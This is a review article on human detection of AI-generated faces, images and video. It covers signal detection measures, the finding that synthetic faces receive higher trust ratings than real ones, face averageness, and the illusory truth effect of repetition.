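# How Sustained Exposure to Fluent AI Output Shifts Human Judgments of Authenticity

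## What authenticity judgments are and how a shift in them is measured

An authenticity judgment is a decision about whether an item is AI-generated or real, meaning that a camera or microphone recorded it from the world or a person wrote it. Until a few years ago, people rarely had reason to make this decision about an ordinary photo. Generated faces, voices, clips and texts now appear in the same feeds and inboxes as everything else, often without a label, and psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists have published many studies of how well people tell the two apart. A newer question is whether steady exposure to AI material changes these judgments, so that someone who has watched a thousand generated clips judges the next clip, real or not, differently than before. This is hard to study, partly because most experiments test people once, for a few minutes.

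Studies in this area often use images from two kinds of generator, GANs and diffusion models. A GAN (generative adversarial network), a design from 2014, has two neural networks. One produces images and the other classifies images as real or generated, and training adjusts the first until the second can no longer distinguish its output from photographs. GANs became very good at generating faces but less good at producing varied images. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until they produce an image that fits a text prompt. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) describes diffusion as the dominant approach today. The distinction matters because many of the older experiments on faces used GAN output, and viewers respond differently to GAN and diffusion faces.

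### Real, true and trustworthy

Studies often conflate three judgments that can differ for the same item. An authenticity judgment is about whether the item is real, and a credibility judgment is about whether what it says or shows is true. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy a person in the item looks or sounds, which viewers usually rate on a scale from 1 to 7. An old photograph of a flooded street, posted as last night's storm, is real, but its message is false. A synthetic newsreader can read a correct weather forecast, and a face can look honest whether or not it belongs to a real person.

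Questionnaires tend to mix judgments of authenticity with judgments of accuracy. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) measured the credibility of an educational video about viruses by averaging ratings of how "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" it was. This scale is standard and sensible for many purposes, but a drop in the average doesn't show whether viewers doubted the footage or the claims about viruses.

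The three judgments also affect one another. In *The More Attractive the More Real?* (2026), Stockner, Convertino and colleagues found that people judged attractive faces correctly more often when the faces were real and less often when they were deepfakes (AI-made likenesses of people). The simplest reading is that people are more likely to call an attractive face "real" whether or not it is, so their impression of the person affects their judgment of the picture.

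The truth default is one of two ideas from psychology that explain much of what people do when they have little evidence. Timothy Levine, the communication researcher who proposed it, explains in IAI's *When to believe lies* that people tend to believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and mostly don't consider that a message might be dishonest. Someone who believes every message is right about the honest ones and wrong about the lies, so their accuracy depends on the proportion of lies they receive. Levine's theory is about honesty. Extending it to authenticity is an analogy, though a natural one, since people have long treated footage as a record of what happened.

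If people have such a default for images, they probably drop it in a laboratory test. An eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), found no significant difference in how people looked at real and generated videos, but their gaze changed once they were asked to spot fakes. Nearly every accuracy figure in this literature comes from people who were already alert to possible fakes.

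The other idea is processing fluency, the ease with which people perceive or understand something. People tend to take ease as a sign of truth and as a reason to trust and like what they see. When Wegmann and colleagues laid a semitransparent copy over their video, viewers found it harder to process and less credible. When they replaced the presenter's face or voice with a fairly crude deepfake, viewers again rated the video less credible, but no harder to process. So flaws in synthetic video can lower its credibility without making it harder to process, perhaps because viewers notice them. Current generators leave fewer flaws of both kinds, those that make a video harder to process and those that don't.

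### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that people judge a set of images, half of them real, and get 65% right. After some exposure to AI material, they judge a comparable set and get 63.5% right. The percentage correct combines two quantities, and one of them may have changed a good deal even though the percentage barely did.

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, pulls them apart. Each item leaves the viewer with some impression of artificiality. Real items scatter around a lower value and AI items around a higher one, in two bell curves that overlap. The viewer has a cut-off somewhere along this scale and answers "AI-generated" to anything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from two observed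 rates. The hit rate is the share of AI items that the viewer calls AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that the viewer calls AI:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell the two kinds apart at all. A negative c means a lean towards "AI-generated", a positive c a lean towards "real". Here are the rates behind the two nearly equal scores:

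| | Before exposure | After exposure |
|---|---|---|
| AI images called "AI" (hit rate) | 70% | 80% |
| Real images called "AI" (false alarm rate) | 40% | 53% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.524 | 0.842 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.253 | 0.075 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.46 |
| Correct answers, half the images being real | 65% | 63.5% |

This judge is no better or worse at telling real images from AI images than before, but has become more suspicious and now judges more than half of the real images to be fake. A researcher who tested only AI images would have reported a ten-point gain in detecting fakes, while one who tested only real images would have reported that the judge was getting worse. Researchers need both rates to distinguish general doubt, which lowers belief in real and fake items alike, from better discrimination.

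The numbers in the table are invented, but their starting point is fairly typical. In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 photographs and 25 AI-generated images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants judged about 68% of the AI images and 41% of the photographs to be AI-generated.

Papers can be hard to compare because some researchers treat "real" as the signal, while here it is always "AI-generated". Switching the signal leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so the −0.46 in the table becomes +0.46, and a careless reader can get the direction of the effect backwards. Perfect scores also complicate comparisons, because z(100%) is infinite and the formulas fail. Researchers usually apply the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. Ten hits out of ten become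 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

A high d′ does not guarantee a high score. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits and compared the results with those of 1,667 adults. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached a d′ of 3.41, against 2.33 for people in their twenties. It identified all 132 generated portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI (c = −0.97). With real and generated portraits weighted equally, its accuracy was therefore 88.6%, practically the same as the 88.5% for people in their twenties, whose criterion, like that of every other age group, was close to zero.

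### How well people do now

How accurately people judge authenticity depends heavily on which items a researcher picks. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and participants got 85.2% right. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people judge pictures of men and women from the image generator Midjourney v7, and participants got 54% right. Both studies used quick web tests of twenty images. But Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing result, reasonably arguing that people who post such images do the same. Kim and Kim had each generator recreate a given photograph and do not report selecting the most convincing results. This difference probably accounts for much of the thirty-point gap,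 although the participants and the real photographs differed too.

Larger datasets give results in between. Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025) drew on about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time and did best on portraits and badly on landscapes. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of faces alone, with 13,197 participants, and found 56.1% accuracy, with better results on real faces than on fake ones. Results varied so much between those studies that the average is not a good guide to any particular case. An earlier analysis, *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers on deepfakes in general and concluded that people detect them at about chance level. Some generated faces are judged real more often than photographs of real faces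 are, an effect researchers call AI hyperrealism.

Averages also hide a difference between images with visible flaws and images without. In the study by Högemann and colleagues, participants recognised 87% of the images from one generator, Kolors, and 29% of those from another, FLUX.1-dev. In an experiment with 130 people, *When Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Hemon-Hildgen and Kam, 2026) found that participants could pick out AI images with visible artifacts, but that for highly realistic ones d′ fell to about zero and answers swung strongly towards "human-made". Hemon-Hildgen and Kam describe this as a two-stage habit in which people look for flaws and, if they find none, assume a human author. This is roughly how a truth default would work for images.

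Results for video are similar. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults, recruited in November 2025, 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half of them generated by OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%, with a d′ of 0.66 and a c of 0.02. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) reports 60% accuracy among 87 viewers. Viewers identified 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those generated from text alone.

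A score on fakes alone should be compared with how often viewers call genuine footage fake, not with 50%, so a score of 43% is not necessarily worse than guessing. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a fake has no visible trace, viewers should call it fake as often as they call genuine footage fake. In its test of short public-speaking clips, that rate was 24%. For one generator, LTX 2.3 working from the first frame of a real video, viewers called the clips fake 25.2% of the time. They in effect could not tell these clips from real footage, although automatic detectors still found traces in them.

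Whether people lean towards answering "real" or "AI" is less settled than the literature sometimes suggests. Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the generated ones AI, which puts c at roughly +0.09, a slight lean towards "real". Nature footage was the only category in which they called more than half of the real clips AI. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that viewers had a general bias towards assuming that a clip was synthetic. Crowd workers in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* leaned more clearly towards "real", seldom calling an authentic video manipulated and missing many manipulations.

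A criterion near zero in a laboratory test is weak evidence of how suspicious people are while scrolling. Participants in the DF26 test were not told how many of their 30 clips were genuine, yet their counts of "real" answers clustered around 15, the true number. People seem to assume that a test is about half genuine and half fake and to spread their answers to match. They have no such expectation in a social media feed.

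### Confidence

In Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, a November 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, 71% were at least somewhat confident that they would recognise an AI-generated video.

Among the adults whose data Kim and colleagues reanalysed, those who rated their own skill higher tended to be somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.38). But confidence does not track the difficulty of the item. Participants in the study by Högemann and colleagues rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 65 for FLUX.1-dev images, only slightly lower than for the other generators, although they got just 29% of these images right. The surer they were about a FLUX.1-dev image, the less often they were correct. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 14 percentage points across all images and about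 40 for that generator. This is what one would expect if people judge by looking for flaws, because finding none in a fake would make them more certain that it was real.

Xue and colleagues distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: expecting too high a score, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too certain of individual answers. On average, their participants erred clearly only in the ranking, placing themselves 12.8 percentile points too high. But the weakest quarter were too certain of their answers (62% certain, 45% right), while the strongest quarter were not certain enough (67% certain, 82% right).

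Chance exaggerates that contrast a little. With only 18 clips each, equally skilled people would have scores with a standard deviation of about 11 points through luck alone. The actual standard deviation was under 14, so the weakest quarter must include many people who were just unlucky. The results on single generators do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

### What would show a lasting shift

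All the figures so far record how a group of people did on one set of items on one day. To show that exposure to AI material has a lasting effect on judgments, an experiment must assign people to the exposure at random and repeat it over days or weeks, as happens in life. The final test must come after a gap, because an effect that appears a minute after exposure may be gone by the evening. The test also needs new items, both real and generated, because people find things more believable simply because they have encountered them before. A comparison group should spend the same time on human-made material and take the same tests, because a first test can itself make people more suspicious.

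Single-session exposure experiments meet some of these requirements. In *seeing is not believing*, a study with 100 participants, one group watched AI-generated videos while a control group watched human-made ones, and then both groups watched human-made clips. This design can show that exposure raises doubt about real footage. It cannot show what happens to d′, because the second phase includes no generated clips, or how long the doubt lasts, because there is no later test.

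Before-and-after designs test the same people twice, which helps if the two tests are equally hard. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) handles this by giving half of the analysts one image set first and the other half the other set first. Training raised their d′ by 0.36 and moved c by −0.12, and the change in c was small enough to be chance. The analysts therefore discriminated better with no reliable change in suspicion, the reverse of the worked example above. In Pavão's test, some volunteers came back for further rounds without any teaching and improved only slightly, but they chose to come back, and there was no comparison group.

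Comparing studies from different years is not a sound way to measure a shift in viewers' judgment, because generators improve every few months. A drop in accuracy between 2023 and 2026 may reflect better fakes rather than any change in viewers. Shykula and colleagues mixed clips from three collections and showed them to an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities. In the same sittings, viewers recognised 74.5% of the fakes from CelebDF++, a collection of face swaps and animated faces, and 69.8% of those from another collection, DeepSpeak v2, but only 52.6% of those from generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Accuracy on real clips stayed between 73% and 76%. If three teams had published these results in three different years, people would have seemed to be getting worse at spotting fakes.

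It would also have looked like a change of attitude. The d′ calculated from the pooled percentages is about 1.35 for CelebDF++ and 0.77 for the newest clips, while c rises from roughly 0.02 to 0.32, a marked lean towards "real", even though nobody became more trusting between clips. The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. That midpoint moves when better fakes come closer to real footage, so c changes even if viewers keep the same cut-off. A change in c is therefore evidence about people only if the items are the same or equally hard. Researchers can solve this by showing a fixed set of items to new samples of people each year. Kim and Kim suggest that growing familiarity may have contributed to the high scores in their study, but add that without repeated measurements they cannot show that anyone has improved.

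The other shortcut is to compare heavy and light users of AI. Among the phone users in Kim and Kim's sample, people who reported more exposure to AI were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25. But they also differed in other ways, especially age, and in a model that included age, confidence and several other factors, exposure had a standardized weight of only 0.07. Even this small association may not be an effect of exposure. People with a good eye for images may enjoy image generators more, and people who follow the technology closely may both use it and read about its flaws. Xue and colleagues found that heavier users of AI tools were more accurate and also more overconfident, which has the same problem. Using the tools may have improved their judgment and inflated their confidence, or confident people may take up new tools sooner. A bigger survey could not distinguish these explanations,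 because the participants would still have chosen their own exposure.

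## Why AI-generated faces are rated more trustworthy than real ones

People judge how trustworthy a stranger looks almost as soon as they see the face, and they can do so without deciding whether the picture is a photograph. In *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that participants trusted AI-generated faces more than real ones. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, says in Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing* that she and Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, had expected viewers to find the generated faces slightly less trustworthy. That reaction could have warned viewers about generated pictures with no visible flaw.

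### The 2022 experiments

Nightingale and Farid made 400 faces of varied gender, age and race with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network from Nvidia. They used a neural network to match each one with a similar real face from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the set of 70,000 photographs used to train StyleGAN2. They then ran three experiments with these 800 faces, using new participants each time. Each participant saw 128 of the faces in a single session.

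Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* gives the results of the first two experiments. In one, 315 people classified faces as real or synthesized and got 48% right, about the same as guessing. In the other, 219 people got 59% right after some training and then feedback on their answers.

In the third experiment, 223 participants read that the study was about the trustworthiness of faces. They then rated each face from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy), with no time limit, and were not asked to spot fakes. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real faces 4.48.

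A gap of 0.34 points is small, but most raters shared it. The t statistic of 14.6 for 223 people implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.35 points across raters. If the individual gaps follow a bell curve, roughly five in six raters gave the synthetic faces the higher average. Chance differences between raters therefore cannot explain the result. A test across raters doesn't establish whether the result would hold for a different 800 faces.

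### Hyperrealism in White faces

The 48% accuracy in the first experiment averaged two different results. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) split the same data by race in *AI Hyperrealism*. Participants had judged 69.5% of the White AI faces to be real, but only 52.2% of the real White faces. For all other faces, the two figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. The d′ for White faces was −0.59, where a negative value means that people detected a difference between AI and real faces but mislabeled them.

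Miller and colleagues then repeated the test with 124 White US adults, using only White faces. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real faces to be real. The researchers think the racial difference arose because about 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, so the generator learned the regularities of White faces best.

To find out what misled people, the researchers had another 610 adults rate the same White faces, without telling them that any were generated. Each person rated the faces on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or familiarity. Together, the ratings explained 62% of the variation in how often the earlier participants had called a face human. With the other attributes held constant, people were more likely to call a face human if it looked well proportioned, familiar and alive in the eyes. They were less likely to if it looked smooth-skinned,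 attractive, symmetrical or memorable.

Some of these cues misled viewers. The AI faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, which made them pass as human. They were also more attractive and more symmetrical, which viewers correctly took as signs of AI, but the misleading cues had more influence overall. A machine-learning classifier given only the human ratings separated AI faces from real ones with 94% accuracy, so viewers could see the relevant differences but misinterpreted them.

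A later experiment by Nightingale, Farid and others is evidence against the hyperrealism explanation for the trust gap, which is that people trust AI faces because those faces look especially real.

### Diffusion faces look less real and earn more trust

McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, added faces from a diffusion model to the comparison. In the first of two experiments described in Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people classified 96 faces, shown in random order, as real or synthesized. They got 58.4% right, and the diffusion faces looked less real to them than the GAN faces. Before any formal test, Farid had written in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that diffusion faces seemed slightly less photorealistic to him.

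In the second experiment, new participants rated 96 faces for trustworthiness on the scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings are set beside those from 2022 here:

| Experiment | Real faces | GAN faces | Diffusion faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | 4.48 | 4.82 | not included |
| McGuire and colleagues | 4.03 | 4.36 | 4.70 |

The gap between GAN and real faces was almost the same as before, 0.33 points compared with 0.34. This is a good replication with new raters, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for new pictures, because McGuire and colleagues took their real and GAN faces from the 2022 pool.

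GAN faces looked more real than diffusion faces but were rated less trustworthy, so realism doesn't explain the difference in trust. Alexis McGuire suggests that two different psychological mechanisms may drive judgments of realism and trustworthiness. That could be right, but the result doesn't require separate mechanisms, because a single feature can push the two judgments in opposite directions. Very smooth skin, for example, might make a person look healthy and pleasant but also make the picture look artificial.

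Judgments of whether a face is real and whether it looks trustworthy can also influence each other when the same person makes both. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI generated* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that used only photographs of real people. Most participants confidently labelled many of the faces fake, and their choices depended strongly on how attractive and trustworthy each person looked to them. McGuire and colleagues avoided this problem by having separate groups make the two judgments.

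### Are AI faces simply more average?

Nightingale and Farid proposed in 2022 that synthetic faces are rated more trustworthy because they resemble an average face, which people trust more. The idea comes from face-space theory, an account of how people perceive and recognise faces. It treats each face as a point in a space whose many dimensions are ways in which faces differ. The average face is at the centre, and most faces lie fairly close to it. Distinctive faces lie far out and are easier to remember because they have few neighbours to be confused with. Faces near the centre seem more familiar and tend to be more attractive. Among real people, those with more typical faces also tend to look more trustworthy.

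There is a good reason to expect GAN faces near the centre. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training data best, and people who use GANs often strengthen this tendency with a method known as the truncation trick. StyleGAN2 builds each face from a list of numbers, w. The trick replaces that list with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average list and ψ is a number that the user chooses, usually between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. Lower values pull every face towards the average, which removes many visible flaws along with much of the variety.

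Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested the explanation on 1,200 faces: the 400 real and 400 GAN faces from 2022, and 400 diffusion faces that McGuire and colleagues had made with Adobe Firefly. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, such as points along the lips and eyelids. After aligning the faces for position, size and rotation, Ivory and Nightingale calculated an average real face for each of eight groups (Black, East Asian, South Asian and White men and women). They measured a face's averageness by how close its landmarks lay to the average for its group.

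Synthetic faces were more average than real ones by about half a standard deviation, and GAN and diffusion faces did not differ reliably in averageness. But averageness had no detectable connection with authenticity judgments. Ivory and Nightingale examined 24 combinations of source, gender and race, and in none of them were more average faces reliably easier or harder to classify as real or synthetic.

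More average faces received higher trust ratings in ten of the 24 combinations and lower ratings in one, real East Asian men. The other 13 showed no reliable trend. The positive trend was most common among GAN faces, appearing in five of eight groups, and was steepest for GAN images of White women, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points for each standard deviation of averageness.

By a rough estimate, averageness could explain less than half of the trust gap. Across all 24 combinations, trust ratings rise by a mean of about 0.18 points per standard deviation of averageness. Synthetic faces are about half a standard deviation more average than real ones, so averageness should raise their ratings by about 0.09 points. The actual gaps are 0.33 points for GAN faces and 0.67 for diffusion faces. For GAN faces alone, the mean rise is steeper, at 0.29 points per standard deviation, but that still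 accounts for only about 0.15 points of their gap. Averageness also cannot explain why people trust diffusion faces more than GAN faces, since the two kinds are about equally average.

The theory could still hold if viewers judge averageness partly from skin, hair and everything around the face, because landmarks capture only the face's shape. The evidence on perceived averageness is mixed. Raters in the study by Miller and colleagues found GAN faces more average than real ones. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that AI faces tend to be "hyper-average", and that super-recognisers, people with exceptional face recognition skills, seem to pick up on this and do slightly better than others at spotting AI faces. According to Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), 36 of that study's 125 participants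 were super-recognisers. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that super-recognisers may be mistaking something else for averageness.

Diffusion faces fit the theory less well. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much each face would stand out in a crowd. Firefly faces scored 3.18 and real faces 3.05. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A face may also stand out because it is good-looking, so the question may measure more than distinctiveness. Still, Firefly faces are more average than real ones when measured by landmarks but less average in viewers' impressions, and they are the most trusted faces of all.

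### Smiles, looks, skin and the choice of pictures

Smiling does not explain why the GAN faces in the 2022 pool were rated more trustworthy. People tend to trust smiling faces more, but 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones. If equal proportions had smiled, the gap in trust would probably have been a little wider. More or warmer smiles could still account for some of the high ratings of Firefly faces, because Ivory and Nightingale's trust analysis did not include happiness.

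Attractiveness is a more promising explanation. It is one of the cues people use to judge trustworthiness, and Miller and colleagues found that viewers rated White GAN faces as more attractive than matched real faces. In a dental study, *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues compared AI-generated images of orthodontic treatment results with photographs of real results. Participants rated the people in the AI images as more attractive and preferred them as employees.

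Attractiveness could also explain why the faces people trust more are not always the ones they judge to be real. Miller and colleagues found that attractive faces were more likely to be taken for AI once other attributes were held constant, while attractiveness ordinarily raises trust. Stockner and colleagues found that people tend to call attractive faces real, but the two findings may be compatible. Attractive faces also tend to look familiar and well proportioned, which makes people more likely to answer "real", so the effect of attractiveness can reverse when an analysis controls for those qualities.

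Researchers could use existing ratings to check how much of the trust gap between GAN-generated and real faces is due to attractiveness. For the 200 White faces in the 2022 pool, Nightingale and Farid have trust ratings, and Miller and colleagues have ratings of attractiveness and 13 other attributes. Comparing AI and real faces of equal attractiveness would show whether any gap in trust remains.

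Ivory and colleagues asked participants which of eight features they had relied on to tell diffusion faces from real ones. People who said they had relied more on skin smoothness classified more faces correctly, and no other feature was associated with accuracy. In the study by Miller and colleagues, smooth skin was not among the attributes that distinguished GAN faces from real ones, but viewers still took it as a sign of AI. None of these experiments measured how smooth skin affects trust, so it is only a guess that it makes Firefly faces look both less real and more trustworthy.

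The choice of pictures may affect trust ratings as much as the faces themselves do. The real faces in these experiments come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so they vary a good deal in lighting, pose and mood. Adobe trained Firefly on its own stock images and on openly licensed ones. Stock photographs tend to show pleasant people in flattering light, because those pictures sell. A generator trained on them might well produce faces that look friendly and a bit like advertising, which would raise ratings of trust and lower ratings of realism. If so, the experiments are partly comparing stock photography with ordinary photography, and people might trust real stock portraits as much as Firefly's faces. None of these experiments has included real stock portraits, although they would be a simple control.

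### Hyperrealism depends on the generator

Ivory and colleagues also checked for hyperrealism and did not find it. Their 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, saw 20 real faces and 20 Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each, after studying a few labelled examples. They got 65.5% right, with a d′ of 0.85, and called about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the Firefly faces real. They leaned towards "real": Ivory and colleagues, who treat "real" as the signal, report a c of −0.24, which becomes +0.24 when "AI-generated" is the signal. (The same people got only 54% right on voices, half of them clones.)

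Four months later, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, reported clear hyperrealism in two age groups. They showed faces to people in a brain scanner and analysed the ratings of 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89. Each participant saw 40 real and 40 generated faces over about 12 minutes and rated each on an 11-point scale from certainly fake to certainly real. Younger adults rated the generated faces 0.25 points more real than the photographs, and older adults rated them 1.11 points more real. The two groups gave the photographs similar ratings, close to the middle of the scale, so the older adults were not more inclined to call everything real.

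The generator is the most obvious difference between the two studies. Washburn and colleagues used StyleGAN2, as did the experiments in which Miller and colleagues found hyperrealism. They set ψ to 1, so the truncation trick did not affect their result. But they then hand-picked their images from a much larger set, leaving out those with obvious flaws or poor quality. Faces near a GAN's average tend to have fewer flaws, so this selection may have restored some of the averageness that setting ψ to 1 had avoided.

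Selecting the generated faces for quality also made the comparison uneven, because Washburn and colleagues picked the real photographs at random. The selected faces can look more real than the photographs even if the generator's typical output does not. This method is a fair way to study the faces that scammers use, since scammers can also pick their best images, but it provides weaker evidence about how GAN faces and photographs compare in general.

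The age groups saw the same sets of pictures, so the choice of images doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Washburn and colleagues point out that older people rely more on familiarity in their judgments, which would put them at a disadvantage with faces that seem familiar for no good reason. The researchers did not measure familiarity, so this explanation is untested.

The brain scans covered 126 of the participants. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) focuses mainly on the anterior insula, a region involved in noticing things that may call for caution. Activity there was lower when people rated a face as more real, and lower for generated faces than for photographs. The second result would be expected from the first, because participants rated the generated faces as more real. The scans link the impression of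 realness to activity in this region, but they do not establish whether low activity causes that impression or follows from it. They also do not explain the age difference, because the insula results were similar in both age groups.

Studies have not settled whether people can tell faces made by current generators from real ones. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people could not tell newer AI images from photographs, even when they knew the faces. But Kim and Kim's participants correctly classified 85% of portraits in a test that used two recent generators. "AI faces" is therefore too broad a category for a general claim about realism. The trust gap has appeared with both a GAN and a diffusion model, but the evidence so far comes from one set of StyleGAN2 faces and one set of Firefly faces,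 both compared with real faces from the same collection.

### How large the trust gap is

The 2022 gap of 0.34 points is less than 6% of the range of the 1-to-7 scale. The same raters gave women's faces an average of 4.94 and men's 4.36, a difference of 0.58 points. The gap between synthetic and real faces was therefore about three-fifths as large as the gender gap. For diffusion faces, the gap is 0.67 points, roughly as large as the gender gap.

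Nightingale and Farid report a standardized effect of d = 0.49, which means that a randomly drawn value for synthetic faces would exceed one for real faces about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Single ratings on a seven-point scale usually vary much more than that, so the standard deviation probably describes the spread of people's average ratings. The advantage for a single rating of one face must therefore be smaller still.

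A swindler who replaces a typical real profile picture with a typical generated one makes a slightly better first impression. Picking the most trustworthy-looking picture out of a hundred, real or generated, probably helps far more. The main advantage of a generator is that it supplies any number of faces that belong to nobody, so no victim can find the photograph's real owner. Participants in these experiments also risked nothing by rating a face as trustworthy, since none were asked to lend money or share a secret. What a swindler writes in messages may easily outweigh how the face looks.

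The source of a face seems to matter little for some purposes. In *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust*, Robbins and Grigoryeva (2024) surveyed 5,001 US adults to measure their trust in strangers, randomly giving each person one of five sets of faces. The sets varied the features of human and synthetic faces, but this had negligible effects on how well the survey worked. Ivory and Nightingale, however, advise researchers not to treat synthetic faces as simple replacements for real ones, especially in studies of perception.

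The higher trust ratings for AI-generated faces reflect first impressions. Every participant rated unfamiliar faces in a single session, and no one compared their ratings before and after weeks of exposure to generated faces.

Trustworthiness ratings were lower in the later study. Real faces from the 2022 pool fell from 4.48 to 4.03, and GAN faces fell from 4.82 to 4.36. Both drops, of about 0.45 points, are larger than the gap between GAN and real faces. Years of generated pictures may have made people less trusting of faces in general, but differences between the studies could also explain the drops. The later raters were different people and saw only some of the original faces. They also saw Firefly faces in the same session, which may have made the other faces look less trustworthy than they would have alone.

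## How seeing the same image or claim again makes it seem more real

Participants in the face experiments rated pictures of strangers they had not seen before. Online, a picture or claim that spreads widely reaches many people several times. Seeing an item before tends to make people find it more believable, even if the first encounter gave them no evidence for it. Psychologists have studied this effect since 1977, usually with written statements, and most call it the illusory truth effect.

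### From a first encounter to a sense of truth

In a typical experiment, participants first read obscure statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", and do a task unrelated to truth, like rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of each statement in a list that mixes these with new ones. The repetition effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements.

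The usual explanation is processing fluency. The first reading leaves a trace in memory that makes the statement easier to take in the second time. Readers don't notice that the ease comes from the earlier reading, and they take it as a sign of truth. This habit is generally sensible, because ease and truth often go together. Hassan and Barber (2021) point out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that, even without repetition, people find statements truer when the font is easy to read or the speech is easy to follow.

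People seem to learn the link between ease and truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, cite research in which the repetition effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood. Someone who sees many polished fakes could therefore learn to distrust ease, though this is speculation.

A newer account, referential theory, puts more weight on how memory changes. A statement connects ideas, here "giraffe" and "425 days". Each encounter strengthens the connection, which makes the statement more coherent. The two accounts are compatible, since a coherent statement is also easier to process.

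### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of how repetition affects the rated truth of statements in 2010, covering 51 studies. Repeated statements scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones in the same test. Ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations from the first encounter to the second. Ye and colleagues analysed 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. With an effect of that size, a randomly drawn score for repeated statements would exceed one for new statements about 60% of the time.

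The effect of repetition did not differ reliably between true and false statements. It was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for standard statements (0.41). It was also smaller when people had to judge the truth of the statements on first seeing them (0.10) than when they simply took them in (0.47). People scrolling through a feed are probably closer to the second group.

The meta-analyses give no clear picture of how the effect changes with time. Dechêne and colleagues found no relation with delay, and Ye and colleagues found no steady decline once they allowed for other differences between studies. But most of these comparisons are between experiments with different people and materials. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the same people for a month. Their 567 British participants sorted 64 statements by topic, and then rated the truth of 16 of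 them and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. They did the same with other statements a day, a week and a month later:

| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

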